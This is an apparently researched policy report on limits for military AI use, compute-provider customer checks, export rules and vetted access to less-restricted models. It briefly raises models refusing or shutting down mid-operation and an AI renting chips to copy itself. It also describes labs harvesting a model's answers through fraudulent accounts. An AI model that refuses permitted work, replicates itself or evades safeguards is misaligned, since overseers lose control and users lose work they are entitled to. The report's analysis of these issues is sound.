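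In the first version, the surveillance clause barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information "as consistent with these authorities", meaning existing laws and orders, so it forbade little that the law didn't already forbid. It would apparently have let the Pentagon buy records of Americans' movements and have a model analyse them. Amodei had cited such purchases as his example of surveillance that is legal only because the law is out of date.

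OpenAI announced an amendment on 2 March that filled much of this gap. The new text bars intentional domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals", explicitly including deliberate tracking with personal data bought from companies. According to OpenAI, the Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement.

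The new text leaves some uncertainty. If an analyst buys the location records of everyone who visited a foreign suspect's hotel, and 3,000 of them turn out to be Americans, the analyst could argue that any tracking of those Americans was not deliberate. The text also opens with "Consistent with applicable laws", which a government lawyer might read as allowing whatever the law allows. The sentence about bought data makes that reading difficult, since it would have little purpose if buying the data lawfully were enough.

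The amendment shows that the Pentagon would accept at least one limit stricter than the law, days after it had moved to expel Anthropic for insisting on limits. OpenAI said it didn't know why Anthropic couldn't reach the same deal. The Pentagon may have cared more about general permission for lawful uses than about any one exception, or it may have found OpenAI easier to deal with.

OpenAI also says the contract protects it if the government changes the rules, because the contract refers to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons "as they exist today". The published extracts only partly support this. They give a date for Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, but only in a sentence about testing. The limit on directing autonomous weapons depends on what law and Pentagon policy require, but includes no date. If the Pentagon rewrote its policy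 to require less human control, it could argue that the contract now required less too. Unpublished parts of the contract may deal with this.

OpenAI's July principles go further than the published contract. They protect everyone within a government's jurisdiction, while the contract protects US persons, a legal term that covers citizens and permanent residents but generally not foreign students on visas. The contract keeps people in charge of high-stakes decisions only where existing rules already require a person's approval. Under the principles, a model may not decide by itself that someone meets the legal standard for arrest, even if no rule requires a person to decide. OpenAI also refuses to support uses that help a government evade audits, elections or other oversight. But OpenAI can revise the principles, and they don't by themselves change a contract the Pentagon has already signed.

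### Who should set the limits

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. The argument behind this accusation is that decisions about force and spying belong to people whom voters can remove from office. A supplier that restricts how the military uses its product makes some of those decisions without being elected, so on this view it should accept every lawful use or not sell to the military at all.

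Thayer (2026), who wrote the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier creates uncertainty for commanders if it "reserves control over lawful military uses". Katsas shared this worry and, in a passage that Reuters quotes, described the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing important operations to fail.

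OpenAI accepts much of the democratic argument. Its principles leave hard decisions about force and privacy to governments that are accountable to the public and act within the law.

The argument is weakest in its claim that a supplier's restriction decides military questions. If a company won't let its model choose targets, the army can still attack them with something else. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors. The argument is much stronger where the military depends on one product and can't replace it quickly. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude, and a dispute during those months could have hurt the Pentagon. Many military uses of AI are also secret, so voters are a poor check on them. In practice, "lawful" often means whatever the government's own lawyers have approved, at least until a court reviews it.

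Anthropic argues that, as in ordinary commerce, sellers may choose what they sell and on what terms, and a buyer who dislikes the terms can go elsewhere, so neither side forces anything on the other. If the two can't agree, Anthropic told the court, "then they should not work together". In an email to the Pentagon on 15 January, Amodei wrote that Anthropic based its proposals on its understanding of how its models behave and fail, and that it wasn't second-guessing the military's knowledge of its own operations.

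That expertise supports the weapons restriction much better than the surveillance one. Anthropic probably knows better than a general how often Claude would mistake an ambulance for a truck full of soldiers, but it has no special knowledge of how much privacy Americans should give up for security. The company did make one technical point about surveillance, that Claude might collect more about Americans than the user intended. But its main objection was that the law is out of date, which is a political judgment.

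Anthropic could answer that it doesn't need expertise to refuse, just as a printer doesn't need expertise to turn down a leaflet. This is a good defence of its right to refuse, but it doesn't give the public a good reason to rely on suppliers' consciences. OpenAI signed its agreement on the day Anthropic's deadline expired, so the military still had access to a frontier model, on different terms.

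Congress could settle the limits by law. Its members are elected and legislate in public, and a law would bind every supplier and the next president as well as this one. Amodei's complaint that the law has not caught up with AI also supports legislation, since it implies that Anthropic's restrictions were a substitute for rules Congress hadn't written.

But Congress is slow, and somebody has to decide what the military may do with these models in the meantime. Congress might also authorise surveillance that a supplier objects to, and a company with a principled objection would still want to refuse the work. The executive branch also applies the statutes, and may do so in ways that few legislators expected. Anthropic's case may be an example, since the company told the court that, as far as it knew, the government had never before used section 4713 against anyone.

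The three positions overlap. Nobody in the litigation disputed that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers, and Thayer grants that a company may decline the government's business. A law could set minimum limits for everyone, and suppliers could still decline particular work before signing a contract. The conflict is harder to resolve when a supplier wants to keep its limits after the military has come to depend on it. The fairest answer is probably to settle the limits before then and to give the military time to switch if either side changes its mind. Henderson's warning matters here because a supplier's freedom to decline is worth much less if the government can label it a security threat for declining.

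### Enforcing limits on classified networks

Even if Anthropic had kept its two restrictions, it could not have checked whether the Pentagon obeyed them. The Northern District of California treated as undisputed that the policy was "a purely contractual limit" on military work, and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. Anthropic can't read the Pentagon's prompts. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't block anything. Once a model is running on a military system, Anthropic can't alter it or switch it off.

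If an officer used Claude to compile files on protesters, Anthropic would have to hear about it from a contractor, a journalist or a whistleblower. Anthropic's lack of access to the model helped it in court, because it meant the company couldn't sabotage Claude in the middle of a battle. It also meant that the restrictions depended heavily on the Pentagon's good faith.

The restrictions may still have had some effect. Large organisations often obey contracts that nobody is checking, because their lawyers read them and their staff don't want to be responsible for a breach. The Pentagon spent months trying to remove the two restrictions, which is some evidence that it did not expect to ignore them.

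Anthropic has more influence before it delivers a model, because it can train the model to refuse certain work. Those refusals work even on a network the company can't see. The Pentagon tests each new model before using it, so it can discover many of the refusals in advance, though probably not all. The D.C. Circuit relied partly on these trained restrictions when it upheld the exclusion. After that ruling, a supplier that builds its limits into a model enforces them more reliably but also gives the government a stronger legal case for calling the supplier a risk.

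OpenAI claims to have solved the enforcement problem by keeping control of the system. It runs its models in the cloud, decides which safeguards to apply, updates the software that looks for misuse, and has staff with security clearances working alongside the government. OpenAI says this lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines, and it could end the contract over a violation. If the arrangement works as described, OpenAI has much more power to interrupt a military operation than Anthropic had. The Pentagon accepted this from OpenAI while citing the fear of interruption as a reason to exclude Anthropic. Its officials might answer that they trusted OpenAI more, or that a supplier that has agreed to let its models be used for all lawful purposes has less reason to interrupt.

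OpenAI's monitoring also has limits. Software could probably flag a request to choose a target without a person's approval. It would have more trouble with an analyst who uploads 50,000 phone locations and asks which phones were together more than once. Whether the contract allows that request depends on facts the file may not show, such as whether the phones belong to Americans, whether the government bought the data and whether a judge approved the search.

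The July principles are worded less confidently than the February announcement. OpenAI accepts that its view into highly sensitive work "may appropriately be limited". It wants government oversight officials to have the access and expertise to check such work, supported by audit logs where the risk justifies them. An inspector general with the right clearance could open the analyst's file, find out where the data came from and ask for the court order. But inspectors work for the government they inspect, and they might treat a breach of OpenAI's contract as less urgent than a breach of the law.

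## Identity and ownership checks on customers for computing power

A provider can check who a customer is even when it can't see what the customer is doing. Banks have long had to verify their customers' identities under know-your-customer (KYC) rules. Since 2023, researchers and the US government have proposed similar checks for companies that rent out compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. The checks would apply to customers who rent chips, such as a model developer or a drone maker training its own recognition software, but not to people who chat with a finished model.

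### How banks check their customers

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) bases its proposal on the duties of American banks. A bank first identifies a new customer by recording details such as its name, legal form and address. It also identifies the customer's beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. It then verifies these details, for example against a company register and the owners' passports. Next it rates the customer's risk and investigates high-risk customers more thoroughly. Once the account is open, the bank monitors it and reports suspicious activity to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury.

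Suppose a furniture importer tells its bank to expect payments of about $50,000 a month to a supplier in Vietnam. If $2 million then arrives from a country where the importer has never done business, the bank has reason to report the transfer and doesn't have to work out what crime, if any, the importer has committed.

The first two steps would work much the same way for a cloud company. A business that can afford thousands of AI chips has a bank account, so it already has its incorporation papers and owners' details ready. Cloud companies can also rate customers much as banks do, by checking them against government lists of sanctioned or restricted firms.

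Cloud companies would find it harder to copy banks' monitoring of customers. A bank can see who paid whom and how much, and in money laundering the payments are themselves part of the crime, but a cloud company's usage records don't show whether a customer is building a weapon. Reporting would also need new institutions. The 2024 federal budget gave FinCEN, the US agency that collects banks' reports, $229 million, including funding for 350 staff, and similar agencies around the world exchange information through a group with 166 members. Egan and Heim found nothing comparable for computing power and proposed a new unit in the Commerce Department.

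The history of customer checks at banks gives some reason for caution. American banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, but for more than a decade after 1972, regulators didn't enforce the reporting rules and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the government fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 in 1985, but customers also became more evasive. Some split larger sums across several days or banks to avoid being reported, a practice called structuring, which Congress eventually made a crime.

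### A proposal for the largest customers

Egan and Heim proposed full checks only for customers who use a very large amount of computing power. They suggested starting at about the amount used to train the leading models of 2023, such as GPT-4, which by one estimate cost $50 million to train. Only a handful of models would have reached that amount at the time.

The cloud company would collect the customer's proof of incorporation, tax number and lists of directors. For each beneficial owner, it would record a date of birth, nationality, home address and government identification number. It would also ask in general terms what the customer wanted the chips for and whether it planned to rent them out to others. Some of these details are meant to expose front companies. For example, a new company with three employees and $60 million of unexplained funding deserves more questions than a well-known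 laboratory.

The company would then report customers who matched a "high-risk" profile set by the government. The suggested warning signs include unclear funding, owners or directors with strong ties to a country of concern, large flows of data to or from such a country, and requests for much more computing power than today's leading models need. Some of these signs are more reliable than others. Unclear funding is suspicious in almost any business, but a director may hold a post at a foreign university only because she is a scientist.

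A customer might cross the threshold gradually. Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, so they can keep a running total, and Egan and Heim suggest warning the customer at 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer who reached it without completing the checks would lose access. Egan and Heim expect few customers to cross the threshold unexpectedly, because orders this large usually involve negotiations with a sales team, and most customers use either far less than the threshold or far more.

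They also want the checks to confirm that a real legal entity is behind every large account, partly because an AI system might otherwise rent chips for itself, for example to run copies of itself.

Cloud companies can still use usage records to check part of what a customer tells them. If a customer says it is running a finished chatbot but keeps thousands of tightly networked chips busy for three months, it is more likely to be training a new model. Heim and colleagues argue that cloud companies could therefore act as record keepers, verifiers and sometimes enforcers for governments. For example, a company could check whether a developer had reported a training run as the law required, and cut off the developer if it hadn't.

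According to Heim and colleagues, such records don't show what data a customer trained on or whether it ran a particular safety test. They hope "confidential computing", which keeps data hidden from the cloud company during processing, could eventually let customers prove such facts without handing over the data. They acknowledge that customers might disguise one kind of work as another, and that methods for classifying work would have to withstand this.

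Neither method would catch the drone maker, because renting 200 chips for a month to train a camera to recognise tanks would use a tiny fraction of the computing power a leading model needs. Egan and Heim accept this gap and note that some specialised models relevant to chemical weapons also need little computing power. They would leave such cases to other safeguards, because checking everyone who trains a model would produce too much information to be useful.

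### The Commerce Department's proposal

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule based on two executive orders. The first, Executive Order 13984 of January 2021, told the department to propose rules requiring US cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign account holders (Justia, 2024). The second, President Biden's October 2023 order on AI, added a requirement to report to the government when foreign customers trained highly capable models.

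Under the proposal, a beneficial owner was anyone who owned at least 25% of a customer or exercised substantial control over it. FinCEN uses the same two tests. The law firm WSGR noted that the proposal would also have let Commerce block particular customers, or set conditions on their cloud access, if it believed they might use that access for malicious cyber activity.

Unlike Egan and Heim's scheme, the identity checks would have applied to foreign customers of any size, including a Portuguese student renting a small server, but not to an American company training the world's largest model. Heim and colleagues recommended extending the record-keeping to domestic customers at the frontier, since a dangerous model could just as well come from an American company. The rule would still have affected Americans, because a cloud company can't tell which customers are foreign without checking something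 about all of them.

The Commerce Department stopped taking comments on 29 April 2024 and has not issued a final rule. Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* lists the proposal as "processing consultation", and AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists it as not finalised. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the main basis for the reports on training runs. The identity checks still have their legal basis because a March 2026 notice continued the national emergency behind the 2021 order (Federal Register, 2026). Commerce could therefore finalise that part of the rule, though it has shown little sign of doing so.

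### The export rule of November 2026

The government has instead reached cloud customers through export controls. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese company could rent the same chips in a data centre in another country, such as Malaysia. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a law firm's briefing, traces this gap to a January 2009 opinion from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office. BIS concluded that its export regulations did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud, and it reaffirmed the opinion in 2014.

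BIS narrowed the gap slightly in May 2025. It warned that providing chips or cloud services to train models for companies headquartered in China might need a licence if the provider knew of a link to military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, Kharon reported. The warning did not cover ordinary commercial training.

Congress has considered closing the gap by law. On 12 January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the *Remote Access Security Act*, which would let BIS regulate remote access directly. The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to Latham & Watkins. Supporters were still campaigning for it in late June, when the advocacy group FDD Action published *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026). A day later, two House members introduced a milder bill, the Cloud Security Act. According to IANS's *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with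 Cloud Security Act* (2026), it would let cloud companies voluntarily report to the Commerce Department any suspected misuse by foreign adversaries.

BIS then issued an interim final rule without waiting for either bill. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, with public comments open until 19 January 2027. BIS (2026) said the rule aims to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the chip restrictions.

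The rule requires a licence for the chips rather than for the cloud service. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that anyone who exports advanced AI chips, or transfers them abroad, needs a licence if they know a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A data centre already serving such customers above the threshold must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions".

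To apply this rule, an exporter has to learn from the data centre who its customers are, and the data centre has to find out who owns them. Morrison Foerster advises data centre operators to review their customer checks. The rule therefore creates something like KYC, but for a much smaller group of customers than the 2024 proposal covered. It doesn't require the operator to record home addresses or ask what a model is for, and it has little effect on a dangerous project run from London or Texas.

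| | Customers covered | Ownership test | Computing threshold | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim | Any customer above the threshold | 25%, or substantial control | Total operations, set near the leading models | A proposal by researchers |
| Commerce's 2024 rule | Foreign customers of any size | 25%, or substantial control | Only for the reports on training | Not finalised |
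| BIS's 2026 rule | Companies from China, Macau and other embargoed countries | Headquarters of the company or its ultimate parent | Capacity of the chips serving them | In force |

### Working out who owns a customer

Suppose an investor in Shanghai owns 60% of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 45% of a drone maker. The usual method is to multiply the two figures, which gives her a 27% share of the drone maker. A cloud company with a 25% ownership threshold would have to identify her and check her details. But a provider that excluded only firms with majority Chinese ownership would accept the drone maker, because her share is well below half.

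She could also get below the first test's threshold by selling a twelfth of her shares in the holding company, which would leave her owning 55% of it and 24.75% of the drone maker. She would still control the holding company, so she would have as much influence over the drone maker as before.

Multiplying stakes can also understate control when each stake is a majority. If the holding company raised its stake in the drone maker from 45% to 51%, her share would come to 30.6%, well below half. But she could outvote everyone else at the holding company, which could outvote everyone else at the drone maker. A majority test that followed control from one company to the next would exclude the firm, while one that multiplied stakes would let it in. A provider that announces a percentage therefore also has to specify how it calculates ownership.

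Even the original 45% might give her control if thousands of small shareholders owned the rest and rarely voted. The second half of the 25% test, "substantial control", is meant for cases like this. Applying it takes judgment, because the cloud company would have to look at who appoints the directors and who can veto a sale, and two reviewers might reach different answers.

BIS's test would probably miss the investor because it depends on where the ultimate parent company has its headquarters. The holding company is in Singapore, and the investor, as a person, has no headquarters. The test would, however, cover a Shanghai design studio owned entirely by a family in Ohio. BIS had already used a similar test for chip sales in a January 2026 licensing rule in the Federal Register, which set a presumption of denial for exports to companies with a parent headquartered in China, even if the companies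 themselves were in another country.

An exporter can often apply this kind of test by reading an annual report, whereas tracing every owner above 25% through four holding companies may take weeks and depend on registries that don't publish the names.

### Exclusions that providers choose for themselves

Some AI companies exclude customers by nationality even though no law requires it. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China or to Chinese-controlled firms elsewhere. If the ban depended only on location, a company in Beijing could open an office in Singapore and sign up from there. The Shanghai investor's drone maker would probably pass if Anthropic judged control by majority ownership, but might not if it looked at who ran the company.

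The restriction applies to the customer regardless of use, so it treats a Chinese-owned game studio in Stockholm that wants help with dialogue the same as a Chinese arms company. A provider might defend this by arguing that it can't see how a model's answers are used later, and that an owner in China may have to cooperate with the Chinese state. This worry is reasonable for a few customers, but the provider can't easily tell which ones, so the rule also excludes many that pose no such risk.

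Exclusions also fail against customers who lie. According to Anthropic, Chinese laboratories harvested Claude's answers through fraudulent accounts. No ownership test would have stopped them, because the names on those accounts didn't lead to the owners. Better verification at sign-up might have caught some of them. Sharing information between competitors, as Egan and Heim recommend for cloud companies, might also have helped by revealing when one customer was using several names.

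Resellers create a similar problem, since a provider that sells to a reseller has checked only the reseller, not the reseller's customers. OpenAI partly addresses this by requiring advance approval for intermediaries that provide access to its models. Egan and Heim propose that cloud companies investigate anyone who rents out chips they have rented from someone else.

### Counting a customer's computation

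Biden's order put the reporting threshold for large models at 10^26 operations, where an operation is a single calculation such as a multiplication. To see how large that is, suppose a customer rents 10,000 chips for 90 days. Each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second at most, and the customer gets 40% of that in practice, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the sum is

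10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10^25 operations.

This is under a third of the threshold. To reach 10^26 in the same 90 days, the customer would need about 32,000 chips.

The 40% utilization figure is a problem for anyone enforcing the threshold, because a bill shows how long the customer had the chips but not how efficiently it used them. Over 120 days, the customer's 10,000 chips could have performed just over 10^26 operations, but at 40% utilization they would have performed only about 4 × 10^25. A rule has to specify which figure counts. The maximum possible number of operations is easier to check and harder to dispute, but using it would bring in customers whose actual use was far below the threshold.

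A rule must also specify whether it counts a single training run or all the customer's computing. Developers usually make many trial runs, and Egan and Heim estimate that a project's total use could be two to four times that of the final run. At four times, the 90-day example would total about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which would put the customer over the threshold even though the final run alone would fall below it.

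This choice matters more since Anthropic published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on 4 December 2026. In it, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 operations in training. He attributed most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms and said that public estimates of the company's training compute had typically been too high.

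A threshold of 10^26 operations per model would therefore have missed most of this year's releases from one of the leading developers. It would also miss a foreign customer who rented American chips to train an equally capable model. Egan and Heim expected regulators to need to lower the threshold, and proposed regular reviews partly because algorithms would improve. A lower threshold would catch more strong models but also more weak ones, because a developer with poor methods can spend 3 × 10^25 operations on a mediocre model. Kaplan's figures also suggest that regulators who relied on outside estimates would have misjudged whether many models exceeded the threshold.

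The statement is a weaker objection to thresholds used to decide whose identity to check. A company that trains several models, tests hundreds of smaller ones and then serves millions of users needs enormous computing power in total, even if no single run is very large. Kaplan himself calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Counting all the computing power each customer uses would still identify the major developers, and the government could then ask them directly what their models can do. This method would work poorly for finding a small team that had made an efficient and dangerous model.

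BIS's November rule avoids some of these difficulties by measuring capacity instead of completed work. Its threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", calculated by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 16,000, so 750 of them reach the threshold. The customer with 10,000 chips would have more than thirteen times that amount before completing any training.

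The two thresholds are far apart. At 40% utilization, 750 chips would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. BIS can set a low threshold because its rule covers only customers from a few countries. If the rule applied to everyone, data centres would have to trace the owners of many universities and medium-sized companies.

A customer might try to stay under the capacity limit by renting 400 chips in each of five places. BIS partly addresses this by counting the capacity of "linked data centers" together. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources and balance work as a unified whole, so five unconnected data centres belonging to different companies would presumably not count as one. But splitting the work would slow the customer down, since training a large model depends on fast connections between chips.

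### Privacy, cost and competition

Privacy is part of what cloud companies sell, and a customer may worry that identity checks will lead to inspection of its work. Egan and Heim answer that their scheme needs only billing records and basic facts about the hardware, which the cloud company already has. This answers the worry about code and data well, but it doesn't address the privacy of the customer's directors and owners. Their home addresses and identity numbers would go into the files of a company they may never have dealt with, and from there perhaps to the government. A large cloud company can probably protect those files as well as a bank can, but thieves have stolen such records from banks too.

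Cloud companies would have to compare customer lists to find a customer who has split an order among them. Egan and Heim suggest using private set intersection, which lets two companies find the names they have in common without revealing the rest. This wouldn't by itself catch a customer who gave each company a different name. Egan and Heim also warn that American competition law may restrict what rivals can share, and ask the government to publish guidance.

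Cost is a serious objection to checks modeled on those in banking. Financial institutions in the United States spent an estimated $40.7 billion on financial crime compliance in 2022. Egan and Heim reply that their checks would apply to very few customers, each paying tens of millions of dollars, so a few days of a compliance officer's time would add little to the price. That reply doesn't apply to the Commerce proposal, which would have required checks on foreigners renting even the cheapest servers. It also weakens if regulators have to lower the threshold every year to keep up with better algorithms.

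Small cloud companies would find the same paperwork harder to afford than Amazon or Microsoft would. Requiring checks only above a certain amount of computing power protects most of them, because few can supply enough chips to train a leading model. But it also gives the customers with the most to hide a reason to seek out providers that don't check. This is less attractive while training across scattered chips remains difficult. If that became easier, more customers could stay below the threshold, and lowering it would bring more small companies under the rules. The government could pay for a shared verification service, so that a company with 20 employees didn't have to trace a customer's chain of owners itself.

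The hardest objection to answer is that if only American cloud companies check their customers, those who dislike the checks can go to foreign providers, and some of them will have honest reasons. Egan and Heim accept that a US-only scheme could weaken the United States' position over time. They point out that American companies owned most of the world's large data centres in 2023, and they want allies to adopt matching rules through an international body like the one that sets standards for banks. Getting countries to comply has taken time in banking, where the standard-setting body dates from 1989 and still publishes a list of countries that don't meet its requirements.

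BIS's rule reduces the problem by applying to the chips wherever they are, so it covers a data centre in Singapore that uses advanced American chips. But Chinese customers can still turn to Chinese chips, and Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban on cloud access partly because it would push China to develop its own. They preferred to let most Chinese companies keep renting computing power, since a cloud company can see how much a tenant uses and switch it off at any time, while a seller can't recall a chip. Whether the new rule preserves that advantage depends on how many licences BIS grants. If it refuses nearly all of them, the customers it most wants to watch will move to data centres that don't have to report to it.

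## Verified access for security and biology work

Even a provider that can read every word of a request benefits from knowing who the customer is. Suppose two people paste the same 40 lines of code into a chatbot and ask whether the flaw in them would let a stranger take over the machine. One runs a hospital's servers and needs to know whether to fix the flaw tonight or next week, while the other wants to break into those servers. A correct answer helps both of them, and the provider can't tell from the question which of them sent it. Asking for a reason doesn't help much, since the attacker can claim to work for the hospital.

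Biologists' questions can be just as ambiguous. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) points out that makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people from. The scientists who developed captopril, a blood pressure drug, isolated parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash, and a poisoner might want help with the same steps. A security tester can show the system owner's permission, but nobody can give that kind of permission for work on a virus, so a biologist has to show that she works at a reputable institution that handles dangerous material safely.

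### What filtering costs

Providers usually rely on classifiers, smaller automated systems that read requests and block the ones that look dangerous. When very few users are malicious, even an accurate classifier blocks mostly innocent people. Suppose a model has a million users, 100 of them malicious, and its classifier catches 95% of the malicious users and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would flag 95 malicious users and about 10,000 innocent ones.

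Malicious users flagged: 100 × 0.95 = 95

Innocent users flagged: 999,900 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

Fewer than one in 100 flagged users are malicious. If the provider made the classifier strict enough to catch 99% of malicious users, and it flagged 5% of the others, it would stop four more malicious users and block about 40,000 more innocent ones.

Companies' figures aren't directly comparable with these because real classifiers judge requests. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported that in June 2026 Anthropic expected the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, its new public model, to trigger in less than 5% of sessions. Biology users were affected more than that average suggests, because Anthropic launched the model with a classifier that stopped almost all biology questions and passed them to a less capable model. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts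 life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported a swift backlash from AI researchers.

In August Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut rerouted biology requests by about 85% in the company's tests. If the classifier in the example made 85% fewer false alarms, it would still flag about 1,500 innocent users, or 16 for every malicious one. Many of them would be the people with the most use for the model. Fable 5 still rerouted professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design, where a closer reading wouldn't help because legitimate and dangerous requests can be identical.

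Verification adds evidence from outside the text. Suppose 9,000 of the innocent users flagged by the original classifier need the model for their work and apply for access, as do all 95 flagged malicious users. Reviewers approve 95% of the innocent applicants and 5% of the malicious ones.

| Illustrative group | Malicious | Innocent | Malicious share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the classifier | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
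| Approved after checks | 5 | 8,550 | 0.06% |
| Still blocked | 90 | 1,449 | 6% |

The checks restore access for most of the honest professionals. But malicious people are still about six times as common in the approved group as among all users, because everyone in the group wanted to do something that looked dangerous. A provider therefore has reason to keep monitoring people after it approves them.

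The number of malicious users who get help also doubles, from the five the classifier missed to ten. Whether helping 8,550 honest people justifies this increase depends on what the extra five can do. A provider might accept the increase for malware analysis but not for work on a virus that could start a pandemic, where the provider would want much stricter reviewers.

### One model in two versions

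Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. They are the same underlying model at the same basic price. Any paying customer can use Fable, but most Claude applications send flagged security questions to an older model, Opus 4.8, and flagged biology questions to Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Only vetted users can get Mythos, which Anthropic describes in *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic had already vetted users on a smaller scale in 2025, when it let some bypass its classifiers after staff had examined their organisation's legitimacy, compliance with company policies and information security.

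Verification loosens the classifier, which can't detect whether a system's owner has agreed to a test. Unlike Anthropic's exceptions for governments, verification doesn't change the usage policy, so a verified tester still needs the owner's permission to attack a system.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three levels of access for security work. In the table, an exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw.

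| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Work unlocked | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised tests of critical systems, such as power grids |
| Main evidence | Identity or business check, description of the work | Also a record of security testing | Authority to test such systems, and an account of what Red Team Access doesn't allow |
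| Default limit on users | None | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

An individual must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Persona Identities, an outside company, runs these checks, according to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, a testing firm can qualify with one strong credential, such as a recent credit in the public register of software flaws. A small firm without such a credential needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates and a recent work sample with confidential parts removed. Anthropic warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

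Some requests remain off limits at every level, including mass destruction of data or devices, attacks that knock a service offline, physical damage, extortion, election interference and anything with "stated malicious intent". The last category covers only users who disclose their intent.

The drone maker could apply for Defense Access to test whether a stranger could hijack its survey drone's radio link, since work on a company's own products counts as internal use. But Anthropic said in October that it is more cautious about organisations that primarily serve military, intelligence or police customers, because they are more likely to pass the capabilities on or repurpose them. If most of the company's sales were armed drones, Anthropic might refuse it access even for purely defensive work.

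Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time, at its sole discretion, if it sees activity that violates its policies. It may also remove a security firm that uses the programme to serve clients without separate approval. If a company on Anthropic's developer platform exceeds its limit on users, all its teams lose their special access until it is back within the limit. Rejected applicants can still use the ordinary models and may reapply after seven days.

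Anthropic says the Life Sciences Verification Program gives life science professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards. It is separate from the programme for security work, so approval for security work doesn't loosen the biology safeguards. This separation makes sense because a penetration testing certificate doesn't show that someone should get help with toxins.

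### OpenAI's programmes

OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for "select institutions" that already have service agreements with the company. OpenAI considers governance and safety indicators, including biosafety and security controls, before it gives an institution a less restricted version of its services. It acknowledges that its standard safeguards cause some researchers a lot of friction. Its general ban on developing biological weapons presumably still applies to approved institutions, as does its right to withhold access.

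These criteria work as a standard, so a university applying to OpenAI can't tell in advance how good its biosafety controls have to be. Much of Anthropic's list for security firms works as a set of rules. A testing firm can check which of the listed documents it has, although Anthropic warns that having them doesn't guarantee approval.

OpenAI also vets people who want to use its models for security work. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported in June that approved defenders could use a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with fewer guardrails to hunt for bugs, study malware and work out how attacks were built. The programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, has accepted at least one individual, Liu, whose *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1* describes enrolling in it and calls Anthropic's programme similar.

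### Small firms and independent researchers

Large organisations find it easier to prove that they are legitimate. A company's own red team, the staff who attack its systems to test them, can support an application with the cybersecurity section of the company's annual report, which a start-up is unlikely to have. Individuals can't apply for Red Team Access. An independent researcher with Defense Access may confirm that a flaw is real, but "exploit development" requires the next level up. Software makers often want a working demonstration before they take a report seriously, and it isn't clear whether a short one counts as exploit development.

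Some smaller applicants can still qualify. A two-person firm can get Red Team Access if it has recently been credited with finding one flaw, and an open-source volunteer can get Defense Access on an ordinary paid plan.

Anthropic also offers defenders the results of its strongest model without letting them instruct it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that most of the risk comes from direct access, which lets a malicious user steer the model. The company's Claude Security product uses Mythos to scan a customer's own code and return a list of flaws with suggested fixes, which a person must approve. The customer can't ask Mythos to write an attack. Anthropic is also giving $35 million in credits to organisations that help secure open-source software.

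This works well for a hospital that only wants its software fixed, but it is less useful to a researcher who needs to ask the model new questions to investigate an odd result. In August, the product was open only to companies on Anthropic's Enterprise plan, and the fund was starting with a few larger grants.

### Stolen and misused accounts

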